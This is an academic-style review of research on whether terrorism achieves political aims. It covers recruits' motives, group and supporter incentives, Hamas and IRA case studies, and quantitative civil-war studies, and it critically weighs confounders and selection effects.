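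The life Antonio described would be a strange choice for someone who mainly wanted company. The rules forbade him to visit or telephone his family. He often spoke to no more than three or four comrades, who could not know his real name or anything about his past, and he sometimes spent days alone. When he thought the police were close, he slept on the midnight train from Rome to Milan and took the next train back. Another Red Brigades leader told the criminologist Xavier Raufer that the group judged recruits by their ability to give up family, friends and a normal life.

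Orsini did not take Antonio entirely at his word. He compared the interview to a fencing match and noticed that Antonio spoke about injustice in much milder language than he had in his own book, which is full of hatred for rich young men. After three decades in prison, Antonio also had a strong reason to believe that his sacrifice had meant something. He was an extreme case, since hundreds of other Italian militants had accepted shorter sentences in return for breaking with their groups.

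Donatella della Porta interviewed a woman from the Red Brigades who spoke of the justice and beauty of sacrifice, but also of feeling "spiritually linked" to her comrades on the run. Her account suggests that belonging and belief can be hard to separate, because she valued these people partly for what they were willing to give up together.

### Studies with comparison groups

In *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors* (2019), Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues combined studies that, unlike Sageman's, compare people who hold radical views, or act on them, with people who don't. They found that sociodemographic traits, which researchers study most, had exceptionally small effects. Many of the stronger factors were ones criminologists already associate with ordinary crime. This counts against treating demographic traits, such as being young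 and single, as good evidence of why people join.

Friends may still matter, but much remains to explain. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, ask why most people in similar conditions never radicalize, and why most who do never turn to violence. Much of the research they review concerns attitudes, because violent extremists are rare and hard to survey. The factors that lead someone to approve of violence may differ from those that lead someone to commit it.

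In 2017, the psychologists Katarzyna Jasko and Arie Kruglanski and the criminologist Gary LaFree compared violent and nonviolent offenders among 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders with radical friends were more likely to have been violent, but those with radical relatives were not. Failures at work and social rejection also predicted violence. Radical friends may have encouraged violence, or people already drawn to violence may have chosen radical friends.

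Jasko and her colleagues tested Kruglanski's theory that people turn to extremism in a quest for significance, the wish to matter and be respected. Humiliation or failure can strengthen this wish. In Kruglanski's account, an ideology then presents violence as a way to satisfy it, and a social network endorses that ideology. The network is only one part of the explanation, and the person wants respect from it, which is different from companionship.

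The anthropologist Scott Atran puts more weight on the group, but also on what it believes. He and his colleagues study identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a threat to the group feels personal. They also study sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material gains. In interviews published in 2017, some fighters on the front line in Iraq said they would put such values before their own families if they had to choose. People who mainly wanted close ties would be unlikely to make that choice.

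Sacred values could also explain why some groups reject compromise. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Atran and colleagues described hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Among people who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession by the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced both. This was a survey, and nothing was at stake in people's answers, but the researchers assigned the deals at random, so the differences between the deals probably caused the different reactions.

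### Belonging, revenge and moral outrage

Some motives are expressive, meaning that violence can satisfy them even if it changes no policy. Revenge is the clearest example. In the DHKP/C survey, 40 percent of the candidates had lost a relative or friend in a terrorist incident. This would be evidence of revenge as a motive only if a smaller share of the people from the same neighborhoods who did not join had suffered such a loss.

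Researchers working for the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (2017) interviewed 43 people from 12 countries who had gone to Syria, or tried to go, as foreign fighters. The interviewees mainly cited outrage at what was happening to other people rather than a need for friends, and many said they wanted to help fellow Sunni Muslims whom they saw as victims. Some faced prosecution, so they had good reason to present themselves as rescuers. They had also given up before reaching their goals, so they were probably less committed than those who stayed.

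The motives differ in what would satisfy them.

| Motive | What satisfies it | Does the group have to win? |
|---|---|---|
| Belonging | Close ties with other members | No |
| Revenge | Harm to those the member blames | No |
| Status or significance | Respect from people who matter to the member | No, though people often admire winners more |
| Moral outrage | An end to the wrong, or a chance to act against it | Yes for the first, no for the second |
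| Political change | A new policy, government or state | Yes, at least in part |

Wanting to belong does not by itself explain why someone would join a group that kills, because a football club or a church offers friendship at much lower risk. Abrahms answers that shared danger makes terrorist groups unusually close, and *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes Sageman comparing friendships in the jihad to those that soldiers form in combat. That may be true of people already in a group, but someone who has not yet joined must either expect such closeness or have another reason to accept the danger.

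Many recruits aren't lonely before they join. Atran reported in 2003 that the psychologist Ariel Merari's team had interviewed the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers. Almost all the bombers were young and unmarried, but as a group they were not friendless, jobless or suicidal. Merari held the organizations mostly responsible. To carry out these attacks, their leaders created close ties among recruits by putting them into cells of three to six people and having them commit to one another to die.

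### From recruits' motives to a group's aims

A terrorist group's leaders can use friendship to hold together members who care little about politics, and still direct them toward a political goal. Similarly, most people who work for a car company joined for the wages, but its managers decide what it produces and pay them to help make it.

Armies have long relied on soldiers whose motives differ from the army's aims. During the Second World War, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's research team asked American combat soldiers what had mattered most in keeping them going. Thirty-nine percent said getting the job done so that they could go home, 14 percent mentioned solidarity with their group, and 5 percent gave idealistic reasons. These motives do little to explain why the army was fighting in Europe. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz argued in 1948 that loyalty to small groups of comrades had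 also kept German soldiers fighting. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that units on the Eastern Front lost men too quickly for such groups to survive, and that ideology mattered more. Whoever is right, comradeship is a poor explanation of who won, since both armies had it.

The Libyan rebels of 2011 fall between the armies and terrorist groups that Abrahms distinguishes. Most had been civilians a few months earlier. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 of them and asked which group they felt most bonded to. Nearly half of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with just over a quarter of those in support roles. These bonds did not prevent the rebels from overthrowing Muammar Gaddafi, with a great deal of help from NATO aircraft, though fighting together may have created the bonds rather than resulted from them.

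Abrahms's argument would be stronger if companionship also motivated leaders. He reports that leaders of several groups could not describe the society they hoped to create. One, a founder of the Red Army Faction, answered, "That is not our concern." But a revolutionary can be vague about the future and still badly want to bring down the government. All the leaders he quotes came from revolutionary left-wing groups, whose goals were unusually open-ended, whereas separatist leaders can usually identify the territory they want for their state.

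The Tony Blair Institute profiled 100 prominent jihadists and found that 51 had belonged to more than one militant group. This could be a sign of loyalty to the wider cause, since people who cared mainly about their comrades might be expected to stay with them. It could also reflect ambition, mergers between groups, or friends who moved together.

Jemaah Islamiyah, the Southeast Asian group behind the 2002 Bali bombings, shows how far leaders can change what a group does. Magouirk, Atran and Sageman (2008), in *Connecting Terrorist Networks*, found that kinship mattered in its networks. But they attribute the attacks of 2000 to 2005 to a militant minority, which rose partly because unplanned events had opened leadership positions. Family ties help explain how that minority held together, but not why it chose to bomb nightclubs when many other members of the network did not.

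### When belonging would cause failure

Members' motives can still affect a group's choices, because leaders need followers. A leader who wants to win chooses the action most likely to succeed among those that would keep enough members for the group to survive. Members' desire to belong therefore reduces the group's chance of success only if the action most likely to succeed overall would leave the group with too few members.

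Suppose a group has 100 members and needs at least 60. Opening talks would give it a 10 percent chance of getting what it wants, and continuing to bomb civilians would give it a 4 percent chance. If 50 members would leave because a settlement would end their life together, the leader has to keep bombing, and the members' desire to belong lowers the group's chance of success by six percentage points. If only 20 would leave, the leader can open talks, and the desire to belong doesn't reduce the group's chance of success, even if all 100 members joined for friendship.

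Companionship can explain why a group lost only if its members valued it above a political gain and believed that peace would end it. They must also have had enough influence over their leaders to block a deal, unless the leaders felt the same way. Members may have this influence if leaders have already lost much of their control. Finally, the group must have had a better option, or companionship cannot be why it lost.

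Peace would probably not end the members' companionship, because people can stay friends after they stop fighting. Mauricio Florez-Morris studied members of three Colombian rebel groups, the M-19, the EPL and the CRS, who had stayed until their group demobilized. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* reports that they stayed for social and practical reasons, for shared beliefs, and because the group made them feel important. Secrecy had also left them few alternatives. Yet all three groups made peace with the government in the early 1990s, and their members gave up their weapons together.

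Belonging may even improve a group's chances of winning. If few people would accept the danger for politics alone, without friendship there might be no group to pursue the cause.

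## The view that terrorism serves the group's survival or its supporters

A terrorist group can lose its war and still make its leaders powerful, or frighten a government into giving its sympathizers part of what they want. Counts of winners and losers leave out both gains because they are based on whether a group achieved its stated demands. Some political scientists therefore think terrorist groups' record looks poor because researchers have judged it by the wrong goal.

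The historian Richard English looked for such gains in a 2016 book on al-Qaida, the Provisional IRA, Hamas and ETA. According to the London Review of Books' *Does Terrorism Work?*, he concluded that all four had failed in their main aims, but he also considered partial victories, tactical successes and the rewards of the struggle itself. The reviewer, the philosopher Thomas Nagel, doubted that these rewards should count as success. His doubt is reasonable, because almost any activity would count as successful if its participants only had to enjoy it.

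### Aims for the movement and aims for the group

In *The Structure of Success*, the political scientist Peter Krause distinguishes strategic aims shared by a whole movement, such as independence, from organizational aims that benefit one group, such as members, money and a higher rank among rivals. He assumes that groups put their own survival and strength first and pursue independence mainly when they expect to run the new state.

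A leader may therefore prefer a later victory to an earlier one that puts somebody else in power. In Manara Magazine's *The Dilemma for Rebel Leaders* (2020), Krause describes a conversation between Menachem Begin of the Irgun and Nathan Yellin-Mor of Lehi, a smaller Zionist armed group. Yellin-Mor worried that the British might leave Palestine before the two organizations were strong enough to take over, and asked whether they should slow their war. In 1977 Yasser Arafat was willing to accept a UN resolution calling for Israel to withdraw from occupied land if the United States promised a Palestinian state with him at its head. Abrahms would also expect leaders to put off a settlement, but for the sake of companionship, whereas Yellin-Mor and Arafat wanted power.

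Fatah's early history shows that a group can grow stronger while its cause suffers. In 1965 it had a few hundred members and was the weakest of four significant Palestinian groups. It began attacking Israel to attract recruits and draw the Arab states into a war. Krause thinks its attacks helped cause the war of June 1967, in which Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza. The war was a disaster for the Palestinian movement, yet within two years Fatah was the strongest Palestinian group and had taken over the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO).

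A weak group can gain recruits in this way because sympathizers often know who carried out an attack, and it can avoid much of the retaliation because the government tends to target the largest group. Krause expects less of this when one group dominates, meaning that no rival is even a third as strong. Among ten Palestinian campaigns since 1965, he counts eight in which rival groups competed without an alliance, and all eight failed. An alliance in 1974 won recognition at the United Nations. Between 1986 and 1996, when he considers Fatah dominant, the Palestinians gained self-governing institutions under the Oslo Accords.

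The argument depends heavily on the last two campaigns, and Schulhofer-Wohl (2015), in *Article Review 30*, questioned both. The 1974 campaign lasts only one year, and a longer period would link the same success with a divided movement. Most accounts of 1986 to 1996 describe Hamas as a powerful new rival to Fatah, which had lost its Gulf state funding after Arafat sided with Saddam Hussein. Three of the four reviewers of Krause's later book in McAllister, Bakke and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-16*, also thought he had neglected the enemy's strength and interests. One of them, Adria Lawrence, doubted that any distribution of power among the Palestinians would have won them a state.

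Krause studies armed violence in general, so the campaigns he examines cannot isolate the effect of attacking civilians. But they suggest that a group's rank in its movement could be a confounder. If lower-ranked groups are more willing to use terrorism and also have less to gain from a settlement, terrorism will be correlated with political failure even if the tactic does no harm.

### Abrahms's response

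Krause first set out the two kinds of aim in a 2013 article, where he also treated the dispute over whether terrorism works as largely about method. Abrahms (2013) replied that Krause had misdescribed the research. Krause had suggested that groups might fail because they are weak, as measured by membership, but Abrahms answered that several studies had controlled for groups' membership, age and outside support and still found that terrorism made concessions less likely. He also cited studies in which attacks increased votes for right-wing parties, and laboratory experiments with similar results.

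He agreed that many terrorists have aims other than political change, but doubted that terrorism helps groups grow. He argued that terrorist groups have few members compared with groups that avoid terrorism. He thought the danger put off recruits and indiscriminate killing drove away sympathizers.

This comparison has the same selection problem as the success rates. A group may use terrorism because it is small, so its size is weak evidence that terrorism kept it small. Fatah grew after it began its attacks. A group can also rise in rank without growing if its rivals shrink. It can also survive because the conflict continues, and Fortna found that civil wars last longer when rebels use terrorism.

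The evidence from public opinion is also more mixed than Abrahms suggests. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, compared places in Israel that suffered different numbers of attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but beyond a certain number, further attacks made them less willing. Attacks also increased the vote for right-wing parties, as Abrahms says, but those parties were moving to the left, so voting for them did not always mean opposing concessions.

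### Supporters who do not want the group to win

Krause focuses on what a group's leaders gain, while Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024) focus on the people outside the group who give it money, shelter and silence. Their paper, *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2025. They compare a terrorist group to an army division, which can fail to achieve its own objectives while the war still serves the government that sent it.

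Their model has three players who disagree about policy. On a scale of policies, the government's ideal is 0, the supporters want something higher, and the group wants something higher still. Each period has three moves:

1. The government chooses a policy.
2. The supporters decide how much help to give the group, at a cost to themselves.
3. The group decides whether to attack.

An attack harms the government and the group, and usually the supporters too. It also gives the group some chance of winning, and a group that wins imposes its ideal policy permanently. Otherwise the government's policy stands and the game repeats. In each period, each player's loss from policy equals the distance between the actual policy and its own ideal. Support benefits the group only if it attacks, by raising its chance of winning and bringing it money and status.

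In an example with invented numbers, the group's ideal policy is 10, the supporters' is 3, and an attack lowers the group's payoff by 1. The discount factor is 0.5, so a gain next period is worth half as much as the same gain now. If the government offers nothing, victory is worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 to the group.

| | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.01 | 0.02 |
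| Value of that chance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value of the support itself | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total gain from attacking | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Cost of attacking | 1 | 1 |
| Best choice | Stay quiet | Attack |

When the group has support, it attacks even though it will lose 98 times out of 100. Its members can judge their chances correctly and still attack, because most of their reward comes from the support.

The supporters would not want this group to win. A policy of 0 is three points from their ideal, but a policy of 10 is seven points away, so the group's victory would leave them 4 points worse off each period, or 8 in total. They would never pay to keep it fighting until it won. Coe and colleagues call support until victory the "weapon of the strong" and think it fits a popular rebellion by a fairly moderate group with a real chance of winning.

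Temporary support, the "weapon of the weak", can still be worthwhile. The weakness here is the supporters', so the argument does not require terrorist groups to be weaker than other rebels. Suppose the supporters expect a policy of 3 and the government offers 0. They back the group for one period, and if the government survives it restores the concession from the next period on. That is worth 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3 to them now. Allowing for the 2 percent chance that the group wins, their expected gain is

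0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 8 = 2.78

They will carry out the threat if the support and the suffering it brings cost them less than this, say 1.7.

The government compares what it saves by refusing with what it would lose from the attack. It saves 3 points for one period if it survives, or 2.94 on average. If an attack does 3 points of damage, the small risk of losing power adds 0.02 × (10 − 3)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.28, which brings the total loss to 3.28, and the government should concede. If an attack does only 2 points of damage, the total loss is 2.28 and the government should refuse. So the threat fails against a government that can protect itself well. It also fails if the government can punish supporters so severely that helping the group is no longer worth it.

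When everyone knows these numbers, the government concedes at once and the group does not attack, just as workers can win a raise by only threatening to strike. Attacks occur in a version of the model where the players are unsure about one another. The full model also counts the group's own gain from a restored concession, since 3 is closer to its ideal than 0. The supporters may then be able to pay the group less than the table shows.

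An extreme group can be more useful to moderate supporters than a moderate one. If the group's ideal were 4 instead of 10, its 2 percent chance of victory would be worth only 0.16. The same support would bring its total to 0.86, which is too little to make it attack. The government also has more to fear from an extreme group's victory. Supporters may therefore help a group whose program they dislike.

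The model treats the supporters as a single person, although any one sympathizer might let the others take the risks. It also assumes that attacks stop when support does, but Al-Qaeda in Iraq raised its own money and so depended much less on support. Coe and colleagues accept that some groups can fight without support, but argue that supporters could still threaten to make such a group stronger.

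### Hamas and the withdrawal from Gaza

Coe and colleagues tested the model on Hamas and the Provisional IRA, which they chose because pollsters had repeatedly surveyed the communities that supported them. The model predicts that supporters will want less than the group does and that concessions will satisfy the supporters rather than the group. Support for violence should then fall, and violence should fall after it.

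Hamas wanted an Islamist government over both Israel and the Palestinian territories. In October 2003, three years into the Palestinian uprising known as the second intifada, 76 percent of Palestinians preferred two states or a single state agreed by both sides, and only 21 percent preferred Palestinian rule over both peoples. Israel made its main concessions of this period in the peace process of the 1990s and in 2005, when it withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza.

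| | Peace process, 1993–2000 | Second intifada, 2000–early 2005 | Withdrawal from Gaza, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians who supported attacks on Israeli civilians | 29% | 53% | 41% |
| Israeli deaths per year | 43 | 190 | 51 |
| Rocket attacks per year | 0 | 890 | 490 |

These figures fit the model, but Israeli deaths had already been falling since 2002. David Makovsky, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, credits the barrier that Israel built in the West Bank with keeping out many suicide bombers. He argues that Israel left Gaza because it had defeated the bombers. He adds that Amram Mitzna, who campaigned for a withdrawal from Gaza in January 2003, led the Labor Party to its worst defeat. But within a year Ariel Sharon, who beat Mitzna, announced his own plan to withdraw, so the election result does not rule out that the attacks influenced the withdrawal.

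US pressure also contributed to Israel's withdrawal from Gaza. Geist Pinfold (2019), in *Territorial Withdrawal as Multilateral Bargaining*, reports that the Bush administration warned Israel that it would no longer tolerate the deadlock. In return for the withdrawal, President Bush wrote to Sharon that a full return to the pre-1967 borders was unrealistic and that Palestinian refugees should settle in a Palestinian state rather than in Israel. The deal therefore gave Palestinians Gaza but weakened their position on borders and refugees.

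Geist Pinfold (2022), in *Security, Terrorism, and Territorial Withdrawal*, lists several Israeli motives for withdrawing, including reducing casualties, making diplomatic gains and keeping a Jewish majority. The wish to avoid casualties supports Coe and colleagues' argument. But he also thinks Israel wanted to stall negotiations, which was hardly a concession to people who wanted a negotiated state.

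The peace process of the 1990s fits the model in a different way. Schulhofer-Wohl writes that Israel signed the Oslo Accords partly because it feared that Hamas's rise would leave it with no Palestinian negotiating partner. An extreme group can therefore help moderates on its own side, even if no one backs it for that purpose.

The polls are better evidence of how Palestinians reasoned. In September 2005, 57 percent said attacks were the most important reason for Israel's withdrawal from Gaza, while 15 percent cited Israel's wish to preserve a Jewish majority. In the same poll, 86 percent expected Israel to reoccupy Gaza or launch a large operation there if rocket fire continued. In polls throughout 2005, most Palestinians opposed further attacks from Gaza after a complete Israeli withdrawal. Many Palestinians thus believed that violence had won the concession and had to stop if they were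 to keep it, though their belief is not evidence that the attacks caused the withdrawal.

They also could not enforce the second half of the bargain. Hamas won the Palestinian election in January 2006, and rocket fire rose again that year. Hamas then seized control of Gaza in 2007, so it had done very well by Krause's organizational standard.

### The IRA and the Good Friday Agreement

Coe and colleagues treat Northern Ireland's Catholics as the IRA's main supporters, but Catholics wanted less than the united Ireland the group was fighting for. In polling from January 1998, 46 percent of Catholics called British withdrawal essential to a settlement, while 78 percent said the same of a bill of rights and 70 percent of police reform. The Good Friday Agreement that April promised equal rights and police reform but kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless a majority voted to leave.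 Republican groups killed about 60 people a year from the late 1970s to 1993 and fewer than ten a year from 1999.

Much of this fall came before the agreement. The IRA called a ceasefire in August 1994, returned to violence in February 1996 and stopped again in July 1997. The prospect of concessions may have produced the ceasefires, but other explanations are possible. The evidence of falling support is even weaker. In 1978, 46 percent of Catholics agreed that IRA members were "basically patriots and idealists", and in 1998 about a quarter had any sympathy with the reasons for republican violence. These are answers to different questions, twenty years apart, so they cannot show that support fell because of the agreement.

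Many of these Catholics also did not support the IRA. Leahy (2025), in *Tactical use of armed struggle*, notes that most northern nationalists backed the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), which sought reform by peaceful means. The IRA drew its support from places such as west Belfast and Derry's Bogside, where the army was more active and there was more violence between the communities.

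Leahy also argues that the IRA's leaders always saw violence as a way to force negotiations and win concessions. Gerry Adams, who led its political wing, wrote in 1986 that nobody could bomb an independent Ireland into existence. If the leaders were willing to compromise, the ordinary strategic model can explain the settlement even without pressure from moderate supporters. According to the Dublin Review of Books, English credits the IRA with a secondary victory of this kind, in that it made itself central to any settlement although it failed to drive Britain out.

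Other scholars believe that informers and political stagnation had weakened the IRA until it had to accept the terms available. Jennifer Todd attributes the settlement to slow changes in the structural relationships that had sustained the conflict. Polls of Catholic opinion cannot distinguish these explanations from Coe and colleagues' account.

The history of the IRA's weapons better supports the model's idea that a concession lasts only as long as the threat behind it. In 1999 almost two-thirds of Catholics opposed complete disarmament before the new Northern Ireland government took office. Leahy finds that the IRA kept weapons until 2005 partly as insurance that Britain and the unionists would carry out the promised reforms.

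### What the supporters paid

Coe and colleagues claim only that terrorism can win concessions for supporters, and they say these may not outweigh the costs. Israeli forces killed more than 3,000 Palestinians during the second intifada. More than 3,500 people died in the Northern Ireland conflict, including hundreds of Catholic civilians killed by loyalist gunmen. The case study of Hamas ends in 2006, so it does not cover the group's attack of October 7, 2023, or the war in which Israel killed tens of thousands of people in Gaza.

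The gains also have to exceed what supporters could have had without the violence. In December 1973 the British and Irish governments and Northern Ireland's moderate parties agreed at Sunningdale that Catholics and Protestants would share power. The IRA opposed the agreement, and a unionist strike brought it down five months later. Seamus Mallon of the SDLP called the 1998 settlement "Sunningdale for slow learners". The two agreements are similar enough that it is hard to credit the later violence with much of what Catholics gained. However, unionist opposition might have wrecked the earlier agreement even if the IRA had accepted it, and Britain might never have proposed it if Northern Ireland had been peaceful.

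Supporters can also make a reasonable choice at every step and still lose overall. In the invented case, one period of support costs 1.7 and brings an expected gain of 2.78. If the government holds out for a second period, the total cost, as valued at the start, rises to 1.7 + 0.85 = 2.55, while the delayed concession is worth at most 1.5. But after the first period, the supporters face the same choice as before, a cost of 1.7 for an expected gain of 2.78. If they again expect the government to give in, they should continue, even though the campaign as a whole is already a loss.

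The model also implies that terrorism can benefit supporters even when groups rarely win. Suppose 100 groups like the one in the example each attack for one period, and every government that survives then concedes. About two groups win, so a researcher comparing results with demands would report a success rate of about 2 percent. But supporters of the 98 losing groups get the policy they wanted, while supporters of the two winning groups end up worse off than if the government had conceded nothing.

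Supporters can create a selection effect through their choice of which groups to back. If they favor extreme groups because those will fight for less in return, the groups that use terrorism will tend to have demands that no government would grant, and their expected success without terrorism, *E*[*Y*₀ | *T*=1], will be low. Their failure would then be poor evidence about whether their violence moved policy, because they would tend to fail whether or not it did.

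To measure the benefit to supporters, a researcher would have to compare communities with similar grievances, some that backed terrorism and others only peaceful movements. That comparison is not possible within Northern Ireland, because Catholics who had always voted for the SDLP got the same police reform and equal rights as those who had sheltered the IRA.

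## Whether the tactic or the group explains the failures

If the weakness argument is right, groups that use terrorism should be weaker than groups that avoid it, and the gap in success should shrink when equally strong groups are compared. Political scientists have tested both predictions mostly on civil wars. Fortna notes in *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?* that every rebel group in a civil war has a strong grievance and can organize violence, yet most do not use terrorism.

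### Whether weaker rebels use more terrorism

Fortna's 2023 study covers rebel groups active between 1970 and 2013. She counted only deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians as terrorism, such as bombing a bus or a public market. Her definition is narrower than the one used here because it leaves out the assassination of prominent civilians. It also leaves out violence meant to stop local people from helping the enemy, since almost all rebels and governments in civil wars use it.

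The narrow definition was meant to favor the weakness argument. Killing a particular official or fighting an army is harder than attacking a crowd, so weak groups should rely most on attacking crowds. Fortna then checked whether various kinds of weakness were associated with more attacks or more deaths.

| Kind of weakness | Result |
|---|---|
| Low fighting strength compared with the government | The few groups at least as strong as the government seemed less likely to use terrorism, but very weak groups were no more likely to use it than weak ones |
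| Little popular support | No consistent relationship overall; in ethnic conflicts, groups with less support killed more people but did not attack more often |
| A strong state, no territory, or a conflict at an early or late stage | No consistent relationship |
| No mountains or forests to hide in | Possibly less terrorism |
| Close to defeat | Possibly less terrorism |

Some of the strongest groups also used terrorism, including the Pakistani Taliban and al-Shabaab in Somalia. With this many measures tested, a few are likely to show a relationship by chance.

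Poor measurement can produce a null result even when a relationship exists. Most terrorist attacks go unclaimed, so researchers often have to guess who was responsible. If they credit some attacks to the wrong groups, a real link between weakness and terrorism will look weaker than it is. Fortna tried several ways of assigning attacks to groups for this reason. She could still have missed a modest link, but probably not one as strong as the phrase "weapon of the weak" implies.

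Stronger rebels seem to do better. In her study of African civil wars, Thomas estimated that rebels weaker than their government had a 15 percent chance of formal talks in a given month, compared with 33 percent for equally strong rebels and 50 percent for stronger ones. But if strength barely affects which rebels use terrorism, as Fortna found, it cannot explain much of the difference in success between rebels who use terrorism in civil wars and those who don't.

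Asal, Brown and Schulzke (2015) took the weakness argument more seriously. In *Kill Them All—Old and Young, Girls and Women and Little Children*, they studied ethnic political organizations and separated the decision to attack civilians from the decision to use violence at all. The distinction matters because a trait that leads groups to take up arms may have nothing to do with whom they attack. They expected organizational weakness, state repression and ideology to make attacks on civilians more likely. But the main difference they report between attacking civilians and using violence in general concerns ideology, so their results offer less support for the weakness argument than they expected.

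*Carrots, Sticks, and Insurgent Targeting of Civilians* criticizes the emphasis on weakness and treats terrorism as a response to government actions, including concessions and force. This would create a different confounder, because a government determined to crush a group might both provoke it into terrorism and refuse to settle with it, whatever the group's strength.

Fortna's result has a large gap because it does not cover groups too small to fight a civil conflict. The Uppsala conflict data, which many of these studies use, include a conflict only if fighting between the two sides kills at least 25 people in a year. Most groups in the RAND count could hardly have reached that level, since nearly two-thirds never had 100 members.

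Studying only groups large enough to fight a civil war can hide the effect of weakness on the use of terrorism. Suppose 900 groups are tiny and 800 of them use terrorism. Another 100 are large enough for a civil war, and 25 of them use it, with the stronger ones as likely to do so as the weaker ones. A researcher studying civil wars would correctly find that weakness made no difference among those 100. Across all 1,000 groups, however, the tiny ones would be more than three times as likely as the large ones to use terrorism. Similarly, height may do little to predict which professional basketball players are best, even though it greatly affects who becomes a professional.

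The weakness argument may therefore be true of the small groups that make up most of the failures in the RAND count. Testing this would require a list of small groups that had a grievance but did not turn to violence. No large list of this kind exists, because few people keep records of small groups that meet for a while and then disband.

### What happens to rebels who use terrorism

Fortna's 2015 article in the journal *International Organization* is the most direct comparison of outcomes. She studied 104 rebel groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, and defined terrorism as a systematic campaign of indiscriminate attacks on public civilian targets. Of these groups, 24 used terrorism, and none of the 24 won outright.

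She then compared the two sets of groups while controlling for the rebels' strength relative to the government and for features of the country and the war, such as how democratic the government was. The predicted chance of a negotiated settlement was 6.6 percent for groups that avoided terrorism and 1.0 percent for groups that used it. The predicted chances of outright victory were 3.4 percent and zero. These percentages depend on the values she set for the other traits, so the gap between the two sets of groups is more informative than the percentages themselves.

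The finding about victory is weaker than it looks, because rebels seldom win. If every group had a 5 percent chance of winning whatever its tactics, 24 groups would produce no winner 29 percent of the time. Even with a 12 percent chance, none would win about one time in twenty. When no group that used terrorism has won in the data, a statistical model will estimate such groups' chance of victory at about zero, even if the true chance is somewhat higher. The finding about settlements is better evidence, because settlements are more common.

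Fortna also found that civil wars last longer when rebels use terrorism. She took this to mean that terrorism may help a group survive while making political success less likely. Long wars may also lead to terrorism, since they give a group more time and more reason to try it. Or these wars may last longer simply because fewer of them end in settlements.

She considered biases that could work in either direction. The table sets out the main ones that affect a comparison like hers.

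| Possible problem | How it would affect terrorism's apparent record |
|---|---|
| Weak groups choose terrorism, and the controls miss part of their weakness | Terrorism looks worse than it is |
| Groups choose terrorism where they expect the government to give in, for example in democracies | Terrorism looks better than it is |
| The data begin in 1989, after the wars that ended colonial rule | Terrorism looks worse, if it helped to win some of those wars |
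| Groups too small to fight a civil war are missing | Terrorism looks better, since most of them achieved little |
| Wars with terrorism last longer, so more of them were unfinished when the data ended | Terrorism looks worse, if some of those groups later won or settled |

If the missing wars of decolonization, such as Algeria's, were added, the number of victories for groups that used terrorism would no longer be zero. But the comparison might not change much, because many independence movements that avoided terrorism also won in those years.

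Some groups that used terrorism have also won more recent wars. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, after a twenty-year war in which its bombings killed thousands of civilians. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which took Damascus in 2024, grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, which had bombed Syrian cities. So terrorist rebels can win, although none did in Fortna's sample. Neither case is good evidence that terrorism works, since both groups mainly fought soldiers and won after their opponents' foreign backers had withdrawn or turned their attention elsewhere.

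Fortna's result agrees with Abrahms's 2012 study of 125 campaigns. The two studies used different samples and measures of success, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the early counts of winners.

### Evidence that attacks bring governments to the table

Two studies of African civil wars suggest the opposite. Thomas followed 106 rebel groups month by month from 1989 to 2010 and recorded whether the government held formal talks with each and how many concessions it offered. Many rebels gain from getting into talks. Thirty-six of the groups had explicitly demanded negotiations, and most concessions came in months when the two sides were meeting.

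She then checked whether a group's attacks in one month predicted talks and concessions in the next. Each additional attack raised the odds of talks by about 16 percent, after controls for the rebels' relative strength, their outside support, the length of the war and other traits. These increases compound, so the predicted chance of talks was about 30 percent with no attacks, 50 percent with six, and about 88 percent with twenty.

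The prediction of 30 percent for a typical group with no attacks looks too high. Thomas recorded talks in 403 months and analyzed 2,220 monthly observations, so talks took place in at most 18 percent of them. The prediction for twenty attacks also needs caution because it depends on very few cases. The average was 0.36 attacks a month, and months with many attacks were rare.

A group that carried out ten attacks in a month received substantial offers of concessions at almost twice the rate of a group that carried out none. Such offers could concern procedure, such as where to hold the talks, so Thomas repeated the analysis with political concessions only. The relationship was weaker but remained. Her estimate implies that a group with ten attacks received about 1.6 times as many political concessions as a group with none.

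Using the previous month's attacks helps establish whether attacks came before talks or concessions, but not whether they caused them. Rebels who expect talks to open may attack more to bargain from a stronger position. Talks also tend to continue from one month to the next, and Thomas did not control for whether the two sides were already talking. She also did not control for how many demands a group made. She counted a concession only if it answered a demand in the same month, so a group that both attacked more and demanded more could receive more concessions even if the attacks had no effect.

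Wood and Kathman (2014), in *Too Much of a Bad Thing?*, also used monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010, but they measured how many civilians the rebels killed and whether, in each month, the war continued or ended in a government victory, a rebel victory or a settlement. They used a competing risks method to estimate how killing civilians changes the chance of one of these endings while accounting for the possibility that another comes first.

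Wood and Kathman found that a settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, up to a point, and then less likely. Their article about the study, Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality*, puts the turning point at about 400 deaths a month. Wood's earlier *Doing Well by Doing Bad* put it in the thousands. Few rebel groups kill at either rate, so for nearly all of them the study associates more killing with a better chance of a settlement.

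Wood and Kathman explain this by arguing that a government has to keep order to win, while rebels benefit from disorder even when they cause it. Killing civilians also signals that the rebels are willing to fight a long and brutal war. When the killing reaches very high levels, the rebels may become so confident of winning that they turn down offers to settle. Wood and Kathman found some preliminary evidence for this, since outright rebel victories seemed to become more likely as settlements became less likely.

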